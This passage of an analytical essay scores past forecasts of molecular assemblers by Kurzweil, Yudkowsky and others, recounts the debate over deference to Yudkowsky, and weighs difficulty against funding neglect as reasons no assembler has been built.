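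Other traders define the assembler more loosely. In *How will the first artificial molecular assembler be constructed?*, they put 45% on a category that covers protein synthesis, DNA origami and RNA tiles, and only 6% on scanning probe microscopes, the instruments that produced the Ottawa results. They gave a combined 17% to two kinds of photolithography, which uses light to shape a material in bulk and seems unsuited to placing individual molecules.

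### Small crowds and distant deadlines

The page with the 14% price for 2030 also includes a much lower estimate from Ben Snodin, a researcher with a relevant doctorate. He put the chance of advanced nanotechnology by 2040 at 1–2% if no transformative AI arrives first. Snodin had spent the equivalent of about nine months full-time on the subject, probably far more than any of the 16 traders.

The two numbers could both be right, because the traders' 14% covers every route to the technology and Snodin's figure excludes those that involve AI. If Snodin is right, nearly all of the 14% must come from the AI routes. Manifold users can in principle separate the routes, and one has posted a market titled *After a superintelligent AI is created, how long will it take* on the time until the first Drexlerian assembler, which at least two independent groups must validate. A companion market, *Will atomically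 precise manufacturing systems be developed before 2040?*, extends the deadline by ten years.

But the price may also be too high because nobody has a good reason to correct it. Suppose a trader in November 2025 thought the true chance was 2%. A bet against the technology cost 86 cents and would pay a dollar in 2030 if it won, so the trader would expect to collect 98 cents. That is a gain of 14% over about four years, or a little over 3% a year, roughly what a savings account might pay without the risk. At the same price, a bet that ran to 2040 would earn less than 1% a year. Play money removes even that incentive, and traders who care about their scores gain more from questions that close next month.

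The incentives are even odder for people who bet that a molecular assembler will be built. If they are right, the machine will make almost everything cheap, so their winnings will matter less to them by the time they collect.

Forecasters also get almost no practice at questions like these. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examined five well-known claims about AI and argued that expert judgement about its timing is likely to be poor, partly because experts rarely learn whether they were right. A weather forecaster can check a prediction the next day, while Brenner had to wait thirty years to check the one he made on *Wired*'s panel.

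## Forecasts by transhumanists and early AI risk writers

Unlike the *Wired* panellists, other writers made assemblers one step in a larger argument, so a wrong date could weaken the rest of it. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil's prediction that people would merge with computers depended on molecular machines. Eliezer Yudkowsky feared that the same machines would destroy humanity unless somebody built a superintelligent AI first, and he co-founded an institute to build one. Yudkowsky expected assemblers by 2010 and Kurzweil by about 2025, and both were wrong.

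### Kurzweil's dates

Kurzweil makes forecasts by measuring how fast a technology has improved and extending the curve. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he presented his "law of accelerating returns", a theory of why technology improves exponentially. The book's best-known dated forecast is that by 2029 a machine will pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell it from a person by conversation alone. He has kept that date ever since.

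Kurzweil applied the method to assemblers on 9 April 2003, at the congressional hearing where Christine Peterson suggested a project of 10–15 years. In *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (Kurzweil, 2003), he estimated that electronic and mechanical devices were shrinking by a factor of 5.6 in each dimension per decade. At that rate, a component 100 nanometres wide in 2003 would be about 3 nanometres wide, a dozen or so atoms, by 2023. He expected a "golden age" of nanotechnology in the 2020s, when people could make almost any product for pennies per pound. He said the most dramatic abilities of assemblers were "a couple of decades away."

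The width of chip features does not measure progress toward a molecular assembler, though. Chipmakers use patterns of light to print features on a flat wafer, and printing smaller ones does not let them pick up a molecule and bond it where they choose.

Kurzweil's favourite example has a similar weakness. He told the committee that in 1985 biochemists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the human genome, so they doubted that anyone could finish it in fifteen years. But if the rate doubles every year, the job takes about thirteen years. The argument worked for DNA because laboratories could already read it, though slowly. In 2003 nobody could build even a small solid by placing reactive molecules, so there was no existing rate to double.

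Kurzweil also told the committee there was a consensus that nano-assembly was feasible. At the same hearing, Peterson asked for an independent review because she saw no such consensus.

Two years later, in *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) settled on 2025 as the approximate date for full molecular nanotechnology, with strong AI, which matches human intelligence, following around 2029. By full molecular nanotechnology he meant assemblers that can turn information into physical products. That nanotechnology forecast has failed. The strict test is the fair one because Kurzweil was describing a mature technology that makes goods, though the forecast might pass the lenient test if "around 2025" stretches to May 2026, when the Ottawa team's four-carbon chains appeared. The physicist Richard Jones reached the same verdict in Soft Machines' *The slow road to digital matter*, calling Drexler's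 version of nanotechnology "largely unrealised" twenty years after Kurzweil's book.

The 2005 book also discusses whether assemblers or strong AI would come first. Strong AI could come first and solve the remaining design problems for assemblers, or assemblers could supply the computers that strong AI needed, along with tiny robots, or nanobots, to scan the brain in enough detail for engineers to copy its methods. Kurzweil found both arguments logical and expected each field to help the other, but he predicted that assemblers would arrive a few years earlier. AI has since advanced far on conventional silicon chips, and no nanobot has scanned anyone's brain. Assemblers now look very unlikely to arrive before AI meets his standard.

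Some of Kurzweil's medical forecasts still have a little time left. He expected nanobots that deliver nutrients straight into the blood, perhaps from a special belt or undershirt, to be "reasonably mature by the late 2020s." Other nanobots would remove waste. The closest things in use today are drug-carrying particles, such as those that deliver the messenger RNA in covid vaccines. Jones points out that these rely on self-assembly and are not based on Drexler's designs. In a 2018 post for the Foresight Institute, James Lewis also credited Kurzweil with predicting widespread nanotechnology-based manufacturing by the late 2020s, with products costing little more than the download of their designs. With three years left, that forecast has no realistic prospect of coming true.

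Kurzweil described a cycle in which a new technology raises unrealistic expectations, then causes disillusionment, and years later brings about a real transformation. He listed nanotechnology as a possible current example, and evidently thought his own forecast date already allowed for the cycle.

Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Nearer* followed in 2024. Live Forever Club's list of points from the book, also titled *The Singularity Is Nearer*, includes the forecast that people will put concepts based on atom-by-atom placement into practice "sometime in the 2030s." According to Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024), Kurzweil expects this to let people print furniture, hot meals and human organs.

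| Development | Date in 2003–2005 | Date in 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI passes the Turing test | 2029 | 2029 | None |
| Assemblers, or atom-by-atom manufacturing | Around 2025 | The 2030s | 5 to 14 years later |
| Nanobots at work in the body | Nutrient nanobots mature by the late 2020s | Medical nanobots in the 2030s | Up to about ten years later |
| Goods for pennies per pound | The 2020s, from nanotechnology | Starting in the late 2020s, from 3D printers | Similar date, different technology |
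| The Singularity | 2045 | The 2040s | Little or none |

Kurzweil has kept his date for AI but moved his date for assemblers past it, so he now expects AI to come first. He still predicts goods for pennies per pound in the 2020s, but he now expects them to come from 3D printers, which build objects from layers of plastic or metal and do not place individual molecules. The arrival of cheap printed goods on time would therefore not count as a success for his original forecast.

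The new wording is also looser. It replaces "full" nanotechnology with "concepts" that somebody will implement, and on a generous reading the Ottawa microscope has already done that. The printed meals and organs show that Kurzweil still means something much more capable, so the strict test should apply again in 2039. Nathaniel Rich's review for the *New York Times*, reprinted in *New Book*, also quotes Kurzweil as saying that technology will transform life "if we can meet the scientific, ethical, social and political challenges." A forecast with that condition can hardly fail, since any delay shows that people haven't met the scientific challenges yet. Treder's forecast had the same problem because it was conditional on the theory working.

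### Yudkowsky's deadline

Yudkowsky was about twenty when he last updated an essay arguing that nanotechnology was close and would probably be fatal. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who has written about the case for AI risk, quotes the essay in a 2022 post, *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*. Yudkowsky believed that Drexler was giving a rough date of 2013, and wrote, "My own guess would be no later than 2010."

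He based this on what laboratories could already do in 1999. They could make any DNA sequence and turn it into a protein. They could also move single atoms with a probe, and had recently used one to form a chemical bond. He concluded that they lacked only knowledge. With a time machine, he argued, later engineers could send back a 100-kilobyte message describing the right protein to make. The protein would build a device that "would give us nanotechnology overnight." In his much later scenarios, a superintelligence takes the place of the time machine and sends DNA sequences to commercial laboratories.

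The thought experiment may be right about what is physically possible, but it can't provide a date because it leaves out the time needed to find the right protein. Yudkowsky remembered a graph that could have given him one. It tracked the smallest size at which people could manipulate material, and it reached single atoms in about 2035, the only one of the three years he mentioned that has not yet passed. He dismissed the graph because it predated the scanning tunnelling microscope and IBM's xenon letters. He also took the invention of "artificial atoms" as the surest sign that nanotechnology was imminent. Artificial atoms are quantum dots, like the ones Silicon Quantum Computing now makes by the thousand, and they are no use for assembling molecules.

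His date was less eccentric than it looks now, since the median answer from *Wired*'s panel four years earlier was also 2010. But his "no later than" made 2010 a deadline, with almost no chance of a later arrival, whereas a median leaves about half the expected arrivals for later years.

He was also unusually sure that the result would be catastrophic. The essay calls deliberate misuse a "virtual certainty," so he was thinking more of war fought with nanotechnology than of replicators escaping by accident. In an early 1999 message to the Extropians, a transhumanist mailing list, he gave humanity at most a 30% chance of survival. For comparison, the median estimate in the 2008 Oxford survey was a 5% chance of extinction from nanotechnology weapons by 2100.

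Yudkowsky's forecast of human extinction counts as a miss because it required the weapons to exist first, and nobody has built the machines that would make them. Readers can therefore judge it without relying on the fact that humans survived, which may seem an unfair test because survivors can never record a correct extinction forecast.

### The race with superintelligence

In a mailing-list message, Yudkowsky gave 2020 as the most realistic date for a self-improving AI that surpasses people, and some time before 2015 for "nanowar." His most optimistic date for his own AI project, which he called Elisson, was 2006, and his earliest date for nanowar was 2003. Nanowar came first in both pairs of dates, and he wanted to reverse that order.

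In the essay, Yudkowsky argued that speed was so important because civilisation would keep changing until it either created superintelligence or wiped itself out, and both outcomes were permanent. He called this "the race between superweapons and superintelligence", a phrase he borrowed from Mitchell Porter, a fellow transhumanist.

In a simple model of the argument, superintelligence has a constant yearly chance *a* of arriving, nanotechnology war has a constant yearly chance *b*, and whichever comes first determines whether humanity survives. The chance that superintelligence comes first is then close to *a*/(*a* + *b*). This matches Yudkowsky's 30% if war is about 2.3 times as likely as superintelligence in any given year. If researchers double the yearly chance of superintelligence, humanity's chance of survival rises from 30% to about 46%, a gain few other projects could match.

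The model counts the arrival of superintelligence as survival. If there is a chance *p* that the AI itself kills everyone, humanity's chance of survival falls to (1 − *p*) × *a*/(*a* + *b*). Speed still helps while *b* is large. But if nanotechnology weapons are nowhere near, *b* is almost zero and the fraction is almost one whatever *a* is, so survival depends almost entirely on *p*. Hurrying then gains almost nothing, and it does harm if rushed work makes the AI more dangerous. The case for speed therefore depended on how soon nanotechnology weapons would arrive.

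Garfinkel understands that this view was a substantial part of why the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now MIRI, was founded. MIRI today warns against building superintelligence, but the institute began by trying to build it, because it thought no other defence could be ready in time. In 2000 it published a best guess that its final AI would surpass human intelligence between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010," depending heavily on funding. That was just early enough to precede the assemblers Yudkowsky expected. The institute also said it believed its design would be friendly to humanity, and that it would not exist if it did not believe this. It began developing a programming language, Flare, to build the AI.

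The institute built no such AI, and 2010 passed without assemblers either. By Garfinkel's account, Yudkowsky later wrote that his early plans had ignored how hard and how important it is to give an AI the right goals. The institute was hurrying because of the assembler forecast, and if it had been more capable, it might have finished a superintelligence before Yudkowsky, its founder, recognised the danger he now considers overwhelming.

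In his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom made a more cautious case for the same order, with superintelligence developed before nanotechnology. He argued that humanity would have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point whatever it did. A superintelligence could advise on policy and speed up nanotechnology, which would shorten the dangerous period between the first destructive replicators and adequate defences against them. Developing nanotechnology first, by contrast, "would do little to diminish the risks of superintelligence."

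Bostrom's argument concerns the order in which superintelligence and assemblers arrive. It names no year, so it can't be scored as a forecast. It is stronger than Yudkowsky's because it doesn't require assemblers to be imminent. Its weakness is the assumption that superintelligence is equally dangerous whenever it arrives. If researchers can use extra years to make AI safer, delaying it has a benefit, and deciding how much delay to accept requires an estimate of when replicators will arrive.

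Kurzweil, by contrast, wrote in his 2005 book that people could at least try to manage the power of nanotechnology, whereas superintelligence "innately cannot be controlled." In 2003 he had reassured Congress by comparing destructive replicators to computer viruses, which defensive software had reduced to a nuisance. He still expected both technologies to arrive and argued against giving up either.

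AI has advanced much further than molecular assemblers, as Yudkowsky and Bostrom wanted. Their reasoning about assemblers had nothing to do with this outcome, because assembler development has barely progressed.

The table leaves out Kurzweil's forecasts about AI and counts repeated statements separately. Yudkowsky's two forecasts should count as one miss because he made them in the same year and on the same grounds. Kurzweil's testimony and his 2025 date are also a single estimate.

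| Statement | Date it implies | Verdict at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 1999 message: nanowar before 2015 | 2014 | Miss |
| Yudkowsky, 1999 essay: "no later than 2010" | 2010 | Miss, at high confidence |
| Bostrom, 2002: superintelligence should come first | None | Unscorable |
| Kurzweil, 2003: golden age in the 2020s | 2029 | Open; very unlikely |
| Kurzweil, 2005: full molecular nanotechnology | Around 2025 | Miss |
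| Kurzweil, 2005: mature nutrient nanobots | 2029 | Open; very unlikely |
| Kurzweil, 2024: atom-by-atom placement | 2039 | Open |

### The dispute over deference

By 2022 Yudkowsky was writing as if misaligned AI, whose goals conflict with human ones, was virtually certain to kill everyone. Few people can check every step of the argument for such a claim, so many move their own estimate towards that of someone they trust. Garfinkel wrote his post to persuade them to give Yudkowsky's estimate as much weight as that of any other clever person who had spent years on the subject, but no more.

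Garfinkel took AI risk seriously but worried that exaggerated estimates would distort priorities, frighten newcomers and damage the field's reputation. As evidence, he listed claims by Yudkowsky that he considered dramatic and overconfident, starting with the nanotechnology forecast and then the Singularity Institute's AI timeline. He regarded these two as clear failures and the rest as more debatable, including Yudkowsky's position in a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson that a small team with little computing power could suddenly produce an AI that transformed the economy.

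Garfinkel admitted that it might be unfair to bring up something Yudkowsky wrote at twenty, but he didn't think twenty was all that young and gave other reasons for including it. Yudkowsky's old belief closely resembled his new one, since in both cases he predicted near-certain doom from an emerging technology. He had thought about the subject a great deal and belonged to the community that discussed it. It also wasn't clear when he had dropped the belief.

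Yudkowsky's defenders objected strongly. One compared the exercise to digging up somebody's old school essays. Yudkowsky's website already told readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. The same defender also objected to the selection, saying it would be easy to compile an equally damaging list for any leading figure in the field. Another argued that pioneers will always have mixed records, and that other people look better only because they never made a large claim. On this view, Yudkowsky is a good guide to which ideas to take seriously, even if his probabilities are too extreme.

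The last reply is a good defence of Yudkowsky as a thinker, but it means conceding most of Garfinkel's point, which was about the probabilities. The disavowal is a better answer because someone who recognises a mistake is less likely to repeat it, though the forecast remains on the record. Garfinkel knew of no place where Yudkowsky had drawn lessons from this particular mistake.

Yudkowsky had discussed the forecast in an imaginary dialogue about "a certain teenaged futurist." He wrote that almost nobody in 1999 attached probability distributions to forecasts, and that the young man had at least been wrong clearly enough to notice, whereas vague, dignified ranges would have hidden the same bad reasoning. He is right that people learn more from a specific forecast that fails than from a range too wide to be wrong. His point about 1999 is a less convincing excuse, because Hanson had proposed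 in *Extropy* years earlier that people bet on scientific claims, and Yudkowsky's own message gave a probability of survival.

Garfinkel later wrote that he had not properly supported his main claim, because he had never worked out how to weigh a poor record against Yudkowsky's long experience and early insight. He thought he should have either defended the claim or presented the post as some evidence about reliability. He also wished he had explained how he found the examples. He had read old papers and mailing lists, formed the impression that a dramatic and confident belief had guided each stage of Yudkowsky's career, and written down the cases that came to mind. When he realised that he couldn't show they were representative, he called them "cherry-picked" and published them anyway. He would also have softened or dropped some of the debatable examples.

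He did not retract the nanotechnology one. He replied that plenty of teenagers write foolish essays, but very few conclude that a new technology will probably kill everyone within a decade and then found an organisation and devote years to stopping it.

A failed prediction is weaker evidence of overconfidence when a critic has searched for it than when it was chosen in advance. As an invented example, suppose a careful forecaster's confident predictions fail 20% of the time and an overconfident forecaster's fail 60% of the time. If we pick one prediction in advance and it fails, the odds that its author is overconfident triple. Now suppose a critic searches ten independent predictions for a failure and reports one. The careful forecaster would have at least one failure 89% of the time and the overconfident one almost always, so the odds rise by only about 12%.

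The nanotechnology forecast falls between these cases, but closer to the first. Garfinkel was looking for mistakes, which weakens the evidence. But anyone looking for the forecast that shaped Yudkowsky's early career would have chosen this one without knowing how it turned out. It is therefore reasonable to treat it as real evidence that he was overconfident at twenty, and as weaker evidence about his judgment in his forties, since he has rejected the work. It justifies moving his extreme probabilities somewhat towards those of other informed people. It cannot show that AI is safe, because his arguments about AI don't depend on assemblers having arrived by 2010.

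A missed forecast is most informative about a new forecast that uses the same method on the same subject. Kurzweil was in his fifties when he forecast molecular assemblers for 2025, and he still derives his dates from exponential trends. The 2025 miss is therefore a direct reason to doubt his newer forecast that atom-by-atom manufacturing will arrive in the 2030s.

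## Why the dates passed

People who have looked back at the missed dates give four explanations: building an assembler was harder than the forecasters thought, hardly anyone tried, no profitable products appeared along the way to attract private money, and readers mistook a study of what is physically possible for a timetable. The first three would each help explain why nobody has built an assembler, while the fourth explains why so many people expected one. The funding history suggests that difficulty was the main cause, though neglect probably delayed the first step by years.

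### The missing tools

Chemists complained early on that Drexler had described a machine without saying how to make the first one. Vince Rotello, a chemist at MIT, said nobody builds a Gothic cathedral before they have the vaulted arch. George Whitesides, who chaired Harvard's chemistry department, objected that the word "assembler" only named something nobody knew how to do. He compared the discussion to planning car production in a world without lathes, drill presses or welders. He answered "Maybe" to the question of whether the devices would work if somebody built them.

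Other scientists called Drexler a flake or compared his work to science fiction, and almost nobody published technical criticism of it before *Nanosystems* appeared in 1992. Rotello and Whitesides made a better objection, which implied that anyone who tried to build an assembler would get stuck at the very beginning for lack of a tool. This happened to Zyvex in 1999, when it could pick up atoms but not put them down precisely. Rotello and Whitesides could be right even if all of Drexler's calculations were correct, because they didn't claim that physics forbade assemblers.

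Philip Moriarty, a University of Nottingham physicist who works with scanning probes, made the same complaint. At a debate in 2005, he pointed out that nobody had yet done the most basic step, pulling a hydrogen atom off a diamond surface, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly*. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Philip Moriarty on September 3, 2014*, he could cite only two notable experiments, from 1999 and 2000, in which a probe had joined atoms or molecules into new molecules. In nearly all the other work, experimenters had slid atoms across surfaces. They needed to know more about the chemistry at the end of their probe tips and to be able to restore it when it changed.

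Moriarty thought that, on an optimistic view, probes might build small solid objects atom by atom in about 30 years, around 2044. He expected silicon to be easier than diamond-like materials because laboratories can prepare large, flat, clean areas of it. The Ottawa team has since succeeded on silicon, making four-carbon chains only twelve years after he spoke, so his estimate may be too long. But his estimate was for nanoparticles, and a chain one step high is well short of a nanoparticle.

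Contamination makes the work difficult, according to an online account by a physicist with a doctorate in scanning tunnelling microscopy. A good vacuum can limit gas molecules to hitting any given spot once a week, but a very reactive surface holds most of what hits it, so after a hundredth of a week (an hour and forty minutes) dirt covers about 1% of it. A stray molecule can shift a nearby atom by ten picometres, which is enough to make the next bond occasionally fail or form in the wrong place. After such an error, the machine is more likely to stick to its own product and tear atoms from both.

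Another participant replied that these were engineering problems, like friction in mechanical engineering. Heat can make a molecular ratchet slip backwards, for example, but the chance of a slip falls exponentially with the energy used per step. If a step uses 20 times the typical thermal energy, the chance is roughly e⁻²⁰, or two in a billion. Reaching one in a trillion, the error rate Drexler wanted, requires about 28 times the thermal energy. This answers the problem of heat well but doesn't address the problem of dirt.

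The same participant noted that early experimenters would struggle to control a handful of atoms whether the design was merely difficult or unworkable. This is a fair defence of the idea's feasibility but not of the dates, because a fifteen-year forecast fails in either case.

### The nanotechnology initiative

Drexler and his supporters blame the funders for the missed dates. Staff from several US agencies began meeting in November 1996 to discuss nanoscale research, according to the National Research Council's *Small Wonders, Endless Frontiers* (2002). In a January 2000 speech at Caltech, where Feynman had taught, President Clinton proposed a $500 million national nanotechnology initiative. *A Progress Check* quotes his remarks about arranging atoms one by one. The National Nanotechnology Initiative's *NNI Supplement to the President’s 2026 Budget* puts total funding since 2001 at nearly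 $47 billion, including $1.45 billion requested for 2026.

Drexler (2004), in *Nanotechnology*, argued that the dream of machines that build with atomic control had made the word "nanotechnology" famous and started the race for funding. Officials and researchers then widened the definition to cover any technology with nanoscale features, so specialists could apply the glamorous name to unrelated work. In his account, the resulting coalition sidelined the original goal because its members misunderstood it, doubted its promise and feared that public worry about its dangers would threaten their grants.

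J. Storrs Hall tells a similar story in *Where Is My Flying Car?*. He treats it as an example of what he calls the Machiavelli effect, in which people who have done well under existing arrangements resist an outsider's idea, using the power that centralised funding gives them. Hall also argues that nobody has seriously tried the route Feynman suggested, in which each workshop builds a smaller one.

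The best evidence for this view comes from the National Academies' 2006 review of the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which Congress requested. The review gave molecular manufacturing four pages. GiveWell found that the review identified no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations but did not accept them as a basis for predicting how fast, accurate or versatile such systems could be. The review recommended funding experiments to find out. More than three years later, Adam Keiper, the editor of The New Atlantis, complained that no federal research money had gone to Drexler's kind of nanotechnology, or even to those experiments.

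An earlier article in The New Atlantis argued that Congress had clearly wanted some of the money to go to molecular manufacturing, because a senator had compared nanotechnology to building a sculpture atom by atom. The metaphor is weak evidence for that, since chemists and materials scientists could describe their own work in the same words, and many did.

Richard Jones, the physicist who judged Kurzweil's forecast a failure, replied to Keiper that the story of the initiative being hijacked was misleading at almost every point. He argued that Feynman's lecture was a loose collection of ideas rather than a plan, and that many researchers had pursued one of those ideas, chemistry with a scanning microscope, but found it harder and less useful than they expected. Jones also estimated that the United States did only a quarter to a third of the world's nanotechnology research, and wrote that the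 American quarrel over Drexler was irrelevant in China, Korea and Japan.

This last point weakens Drexler's account the most. A coalition in Washington could keep an assembler project out of the American budget, but it could not stop a laboratory in Tokyo or Beijing from pursuing one. Entrenched hostility should also fade with time. According to Nanotechnology Now, Christine Peterson, then president of the Foresight Institute, predicted in December 2003 that the public would get the technology sooner or later because "Science progresses, retirement by retirement." Twelve years later, GiveWell still found no focused effort.

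### What the money bought

A few funders did pay for work aimed at assemblers or at tools for building them.

| Effort | Began | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Zyvex, up to 2006 | 1997 | More than $40 million, much of it Von Ehr's own |
| British Ideas Factory | 2007 | £1.5 million for three projects |
| Moriarty's diamond mechanosynthesis grant | 2008 | £1.53 million over five years |
| Consortium led by Zyvex Labs | 2008 | $15 million over five years |
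| US Department of Energy research awards | 2018 | About $7.9 million for five projects |
| US Department of Energy small-business awards | Later | At least $4.5 million for four projects |

The Ideas Factory was a week-long meeting at which British scientists from different fields invented projects on the "software control of matter." Jones, who ran it, described the projects in *New projects for the Software Control of Matter*. One group planned to build a machine that joins molecular blocks in an order coded by DNA. Another planned to position molecules and nanoscale parts to make working devices, and Nanowerk (2007) reported that this group hoped to build a three-dimensional network of atoms. The third project, the Matter Compiler, which is unrelated to the Atomic Machines product, was to work out the software and control engineering.

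Jones thought the ideas deserved much more money, but he called the projects' timetables "essentially imaginative" because scientists attempting something so ambitious have to try things and see what works. A DNA machine can now do roughly what the first group proposed, but there is still no general-purpose machine for the software to control.

Moriarty's five-year grant came closest to testing Drexler's proposal directly. It grew out of discussions with Robert Freitas and funded work to find out whether a probe could build diamond atom by atom. The grant had ended by the time Moriarty gave his 30-year estimate for small solid objects.

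Zyvex Labs says the consortium's money came in equal parts from Zyvex, the state of Texas and DARPA, the US military's research agency. The consortium planned to start with silicon structures made one at a time, then produce quantum dots in volume at practical cost, according to Nanowerk's *DARPA and technology fund award $9.7 million grant to atomically precise manufacturing* (2008). In *The Tip-Based Nanofabrication Program*, DARPA's programme manager, Kenny, wanted "controlled diversity," meaning structures that differed by design, rather than disordered ones or identical copies. Zyvex Labs now sells a hydrogen lithography machine, but it is not intended for manufacturing.

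InterNano noted that the US Department of Energy's 2018 awards followed its manufacturing office's first full research call to include atomically precise manufacturing, after several years of small-business grants. David Forrest, one of the office's technology managers, was a longtime member of the Foresight Institute. The department's *Emerging Research Exploration* (2018) lists the projects. A University of Texas at Dallas team aimed to make the tips of "molecular assembler" microscopes 100 to 1,000 times faster, and a UCLA-led team wanted sharp tools to grab and position molecules. The Dana-Farber Cancer Institute proposed billions of molecular printers for flat products. Later small-business awards, also listed by the department, were for atomic precision in microelectronics, which is further from Drexler's goal.

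At two dollars to the pound, the approximate rate in 2007, the table totals about $73 million. DARPA's share and the Department of Energy's awards make up about $17 million of that, or one dollar for every 2,700 in the national initiative's budget. The table omits some spending, such as the Ottawa company's, and some of Zyvex's $40 million came from federal grants. But even if the true federal figure were ten times higher, it would be less than half of one per cent of the initiative's budget.

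### Difficulty or neglect?

Keiper was therefore almost right about the money, but few of the scientists who developed the necessary tools saw their work as part of Drexler's project. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Richard Jones on September 30, 2014* (2014) records Jones's estimate that funders had put something like £1 billion into scanning tunnelling microscopy. In his view, people invested in the field after IBM's early successes, but the hoped-for advances did not come and the money dried up. Anyone building an assembler by that route would also have needed better probes, so funders did pay for a large part of the relevant research.

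The projects had $73 million, spread over two decades and several countries, and would probably have failed to produce an assembler even if a billion dollars could have done so in ten years. Where they got stuck is therefore more informative than the fact that they failed.

Zyvex had plenty of money at first, but its scientists lacked a design to work from. Von Ehr told D Magazine that he gave his first physicist "an unlimited budget, and he exceeded it." The company bought ten powerful microscopes, one for $350,000, according to the Foresight Institute. Von Ehr told his scientists to use one machine to assemble the parts of another like it, which is close to the route Hall says nobody tried. When they asked what the parts looked like, how big they were and what forces they needed, he replied that they were the ones with the PhDs. Whitesides, an outside critic, had made much the same complaint,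 that the plan called for a machine without explaining how to make it.

The Ottawa team's work is the best evidence that neglect delayed progress. A small company concentrated on the problem of the tip and solved it well enough to build carbon structures. If a government had paid for similar work in 2006, when the National Academies recommended experiments, those structures might have appeared ten years earlier. The forecasts would still have been wrong, because even with a working tip the team has so far made an 18-atom pattern, and most of the work needed to build an assembler remains.

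Difficulty and neglect are hard to separate as causes, because funders ask experts which projects are promising. If the experts think a machine is out of reach, the project gets no money and makes no progress. Its supporters then blame the lack of money, and its critics say they were right. Drexler described this problem to GiveWell in October 2014, saying that the lack of agreement about feasibility and the best route was itself holding the field back.

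Two efforts had funding that did not depend on what most experts thought, which helps separate the two explanations. Von Ehr was spending his own fortune on Zyvex, "against all standard business wisdom," as a scientist who worked with the company put it. The British research council had set aside £1.5 million for the Ideas Factory before anyone had invented the projects. In both cases the scientists made useful things but came nowhere near an assembler, which fits the view that the experts were roughly right about the difficulty. The evidence is weak, though, because only Zyvex had a substantial budget.

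IEEE Spectrum's *Is a Lack of Government Funding Holding Back Molecular Nanotechnology?* asked more bluntly why others couldn't win grants when Moriarty had. It added that supporters of molecular nanotechnology had found money for Singularity University, which taught people about the technology's possible results. The article advised them to win over governments with experiments, as Moriarty had. This is sensible advice, but one successful applicant doesn't show that the others had a fair chance. Jones himself suspected that the competitive, specialised culture of American science worked against grand visions like Drexler's.

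The experts also knew less about the subject than one would expect from their titles. Moriarty said that few nanoscientists knew Drexler's work well. Britain's Royal Society dismissed molecular manufacturing in a 2004 report, but GiveWell found that the report had only two pages on the subject and cited very few sources. Such opinions deserve little weight on whether a finished nanofactory would run. But the dates depended on existing tools, which these scientists used every day, so their opinions deserve more weight on how far those tools were from building a nanofactory.

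### A state that could run a Manhattan Project

Peter McCluskey, who had followed the field for years, once thought that the US would probably have nanotechnology by now if there had been credible fears in 2001 that al-Qaeda was researching it. By 2022 he had changed his mind, partly because he had read about the Manhattan Project and watched the response to covid. He argued that Drexler had assumed at least one government could still run a project like Manhattan or Apollo, but that the United States had that ability only from about 1940 to 1969. He thought ordinary politics returned to every large project once people stopped believing that an enemy could conquer the country. He also blamed a loss of trust, which he tentatively traced to the decline of Christianity.

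McCluskey may be right that no government could have organised a crash programme, but such a programme might have failed anyway. Physicists had split uranium before the Manhattan Project began, and a rocket had put a person in orbit before Kennedy set the goal of a Moon landing. By contrast, when Drexler made his forecasts, nobody had demonstrated the basic operation of an assembler, which is to build up a solid by placing reactive molecules. McCluskey wrote that the technology needs a lot of basic research on tools, and money speeds up that kind of research less reliably than it speeds up the development of something already demonstrated.

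Drexler's forecasts also did not clearly depend on a wartime effort. His reply to Gore may have assumed only the kind of support that biotechnology received, which is a much weaker condition. The religious part of the argument doesn't explain why Japan and China, which have a very different religious history, haven't built an assembler either.

### Products along the way

Drexler's fifteen-year plan assumed that each stage would produce something useful enough to pay for the next. Computer chips had developed that way for decades, and Von Ehr, who came from software, expected nanotechnology to move at a similar speed, according to the Science History Institute's *Oral history interview with James R. Von Ehr* (2011).

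Zyvex built its business on the same assumption. In a 2004 passage from its website that Freitas and Merkle reproduce, the company claimed that all its products had come out of the work towards an assembler, and that early prototypes would make small quantities of very valuable goods. The products it sold included a carbon-nanotube additive used in lighter bicycle handlebars. In 2005 it took in $10.3 million, nearly enough to cover its costs, but it had never made a profit.

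Handlebar buyers pay for better nanotube materials, which can be made without positioning individual molecules. Likewise, most laboratories buy scanning probes to look at surfaces rather than to build on them. Zyvex therefore depended on grants and its founder, Von Ehr, to fund the harder research on molecular assembly. When the government closed the Advanced Technology Program, which had supported some of that work, Von Ehr dismissed the company's president and took over management himself. Zyvex split into three companies, and he sold one.

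Few private investors were likely to take his place. Jones told Open Philanthropy that even the most patient ones generally want a return within five years. McCluskey added that they might not profit even if the technology worked, because the first general-purpose assemblers would help people build better ones, and the profits could go to whoever built those. He compared this to early operating systems, where IBM, Bell Labs and DEC did pioneering work but gained little advantage over Microsoft and Apple from it.

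However, the lack of products is partly a result of how difficult the machines were to build. Drexler had allowed about five years for each stage, which is about as long as Jones's investors would accept. If a useful molecular manipulator had appeared on schedule in 1997, somebody would probably have paid for the next stage.

Self-assembly attracted private money more easily because it produces things companies can sell, such as particles that deliver drugs. Jones and Drexler both considered it the more promising route. Drexler expected soft machines to build hard ones, but Jones saw no clear way to make that transition. He could not rule it out on technical grounds. If his doubts are right, the products that attracted investors were not steps towards an assembler.

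Drexler has since proposed a machine to fill the gap between the two. GiveWell describes it as a printer made of biological molecules that would work in solution and move its head in steps of about a nanometre. The head would uncover reactive spots on a surface where passing building blocks could attach. The printer would be too floppy to place small molecules precisely but could be useful in its own right. Drexler and Adam Marblestone, a researcher at MIT, organised a workshop on such printers, which they discussed with Open Philanthropy (2016).

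Quantum computing may finally provide customers who need individual atoms in exact places. Zyvex's consortium was already aiming at quantum dots in 2008, and Silicon Quantum Computing now has a working product. But these customers want phosphorus in silicon, so they have no reason to pay for a machine that makes a wide range of things or its own parts.

### A design read as a timetable

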